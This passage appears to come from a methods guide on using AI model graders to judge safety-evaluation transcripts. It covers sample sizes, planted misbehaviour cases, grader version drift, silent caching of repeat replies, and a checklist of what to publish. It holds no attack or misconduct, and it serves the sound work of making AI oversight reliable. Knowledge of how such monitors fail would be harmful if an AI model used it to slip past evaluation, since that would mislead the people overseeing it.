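A small team could compare two AI models on 150 transcripts each, half of them governed by the rewritten clause. Three model graders grade each transcript once under each specification, for 1,800 verdicts. They grade 50 of the transcripts twice more under one specification to measure repeat noise, which adds 300. They grade 130 planted cases, 100 acceptable and 30 with misbehaviour, once under the new rules, for another 390. Two people each grade the same random sample of 60 transcripts, 30 from each AI model. The total is about 2,500 model verdicts and 120 human ones, roughly a tenth of the full study.

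The margin of error would be 7 points for both the gap between the AI models and the effect of the new clause, which is small enough to distinguish a 16-point fall in disagreement from no fall. It would be 4 points for specificity and at least 10 points for human-corrected flag rates. The team would learn very little about how leniency varies among graders in general. If the team can make only one addition, more human labels would probably help most.

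### What to report

Identifying a grader requires its version as well as its name. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of conference submissions accepted fell by 52 percentage points when one version of Claude Opus was replaced with a later one, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers.

A new version can also stop distinguishing good work from bad. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. They suggest testing a new version on about 200 gradings before switching to it. If the new version hardly separates the items, the evaluator shouldn't use it for that task. If it ranks them differently from the old version, the evaluator has to regrade the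 old items, because adjusting for leniency is enough only when the order has stayed the same.

The same model may grade the same answers differently on different days. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, had Gemini regrade 150 answers after one day. Gemini had originally labelled 75 of them as endorsing a stereotype, and on regrading it removed that label from 24 and added it to none. The likely cause was an automatic update to the program Ferrara used to reach the model. After the update, the program added about 520 tokens of its own text to each request. Ferrara then kept the program at one version and regraded the affected comparisons on a single day. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had every grader score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end.

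Repeats can also fail without any visible error. The service Anand used to reach the graders initially returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made repeat noise look like zero. Anand also audited papers that used model graders to compare AI systems. Only about one in five reported whether the evaluation had been run more than once, and about one in six controlled the order in which graders saw the answers.

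A safety evaluation should therefore publish:

- each grader's exact version, full prompt and settings, the version of the software that called it, and the dates of the first and last verdicts
- the complete specification, including any earlier wording used for comparison
- how the evaluator chose the transcripts, and whether suspicious ones were more likely to be included
- whether graders saw one transcript at a time, and how the evaluator set the order
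- the number of readings per transcript, a check that they weren't stored copies, and the rule for combining verdicts
- how many transcripts each grader refused to grade or returned without a readable verdict
- who the human graders were, what they knew about each transcript, and how often they disagreed before any discussion
- how the evaluator made the planted cases, and each grader's errors on them as counts as well as percentages
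- the flag rate before and after correction, with the number of human labels
- whether the margin of error covers only this panel or other graders too
- the individual verdicts, where privacy allows, so that others can apply a different voting rule
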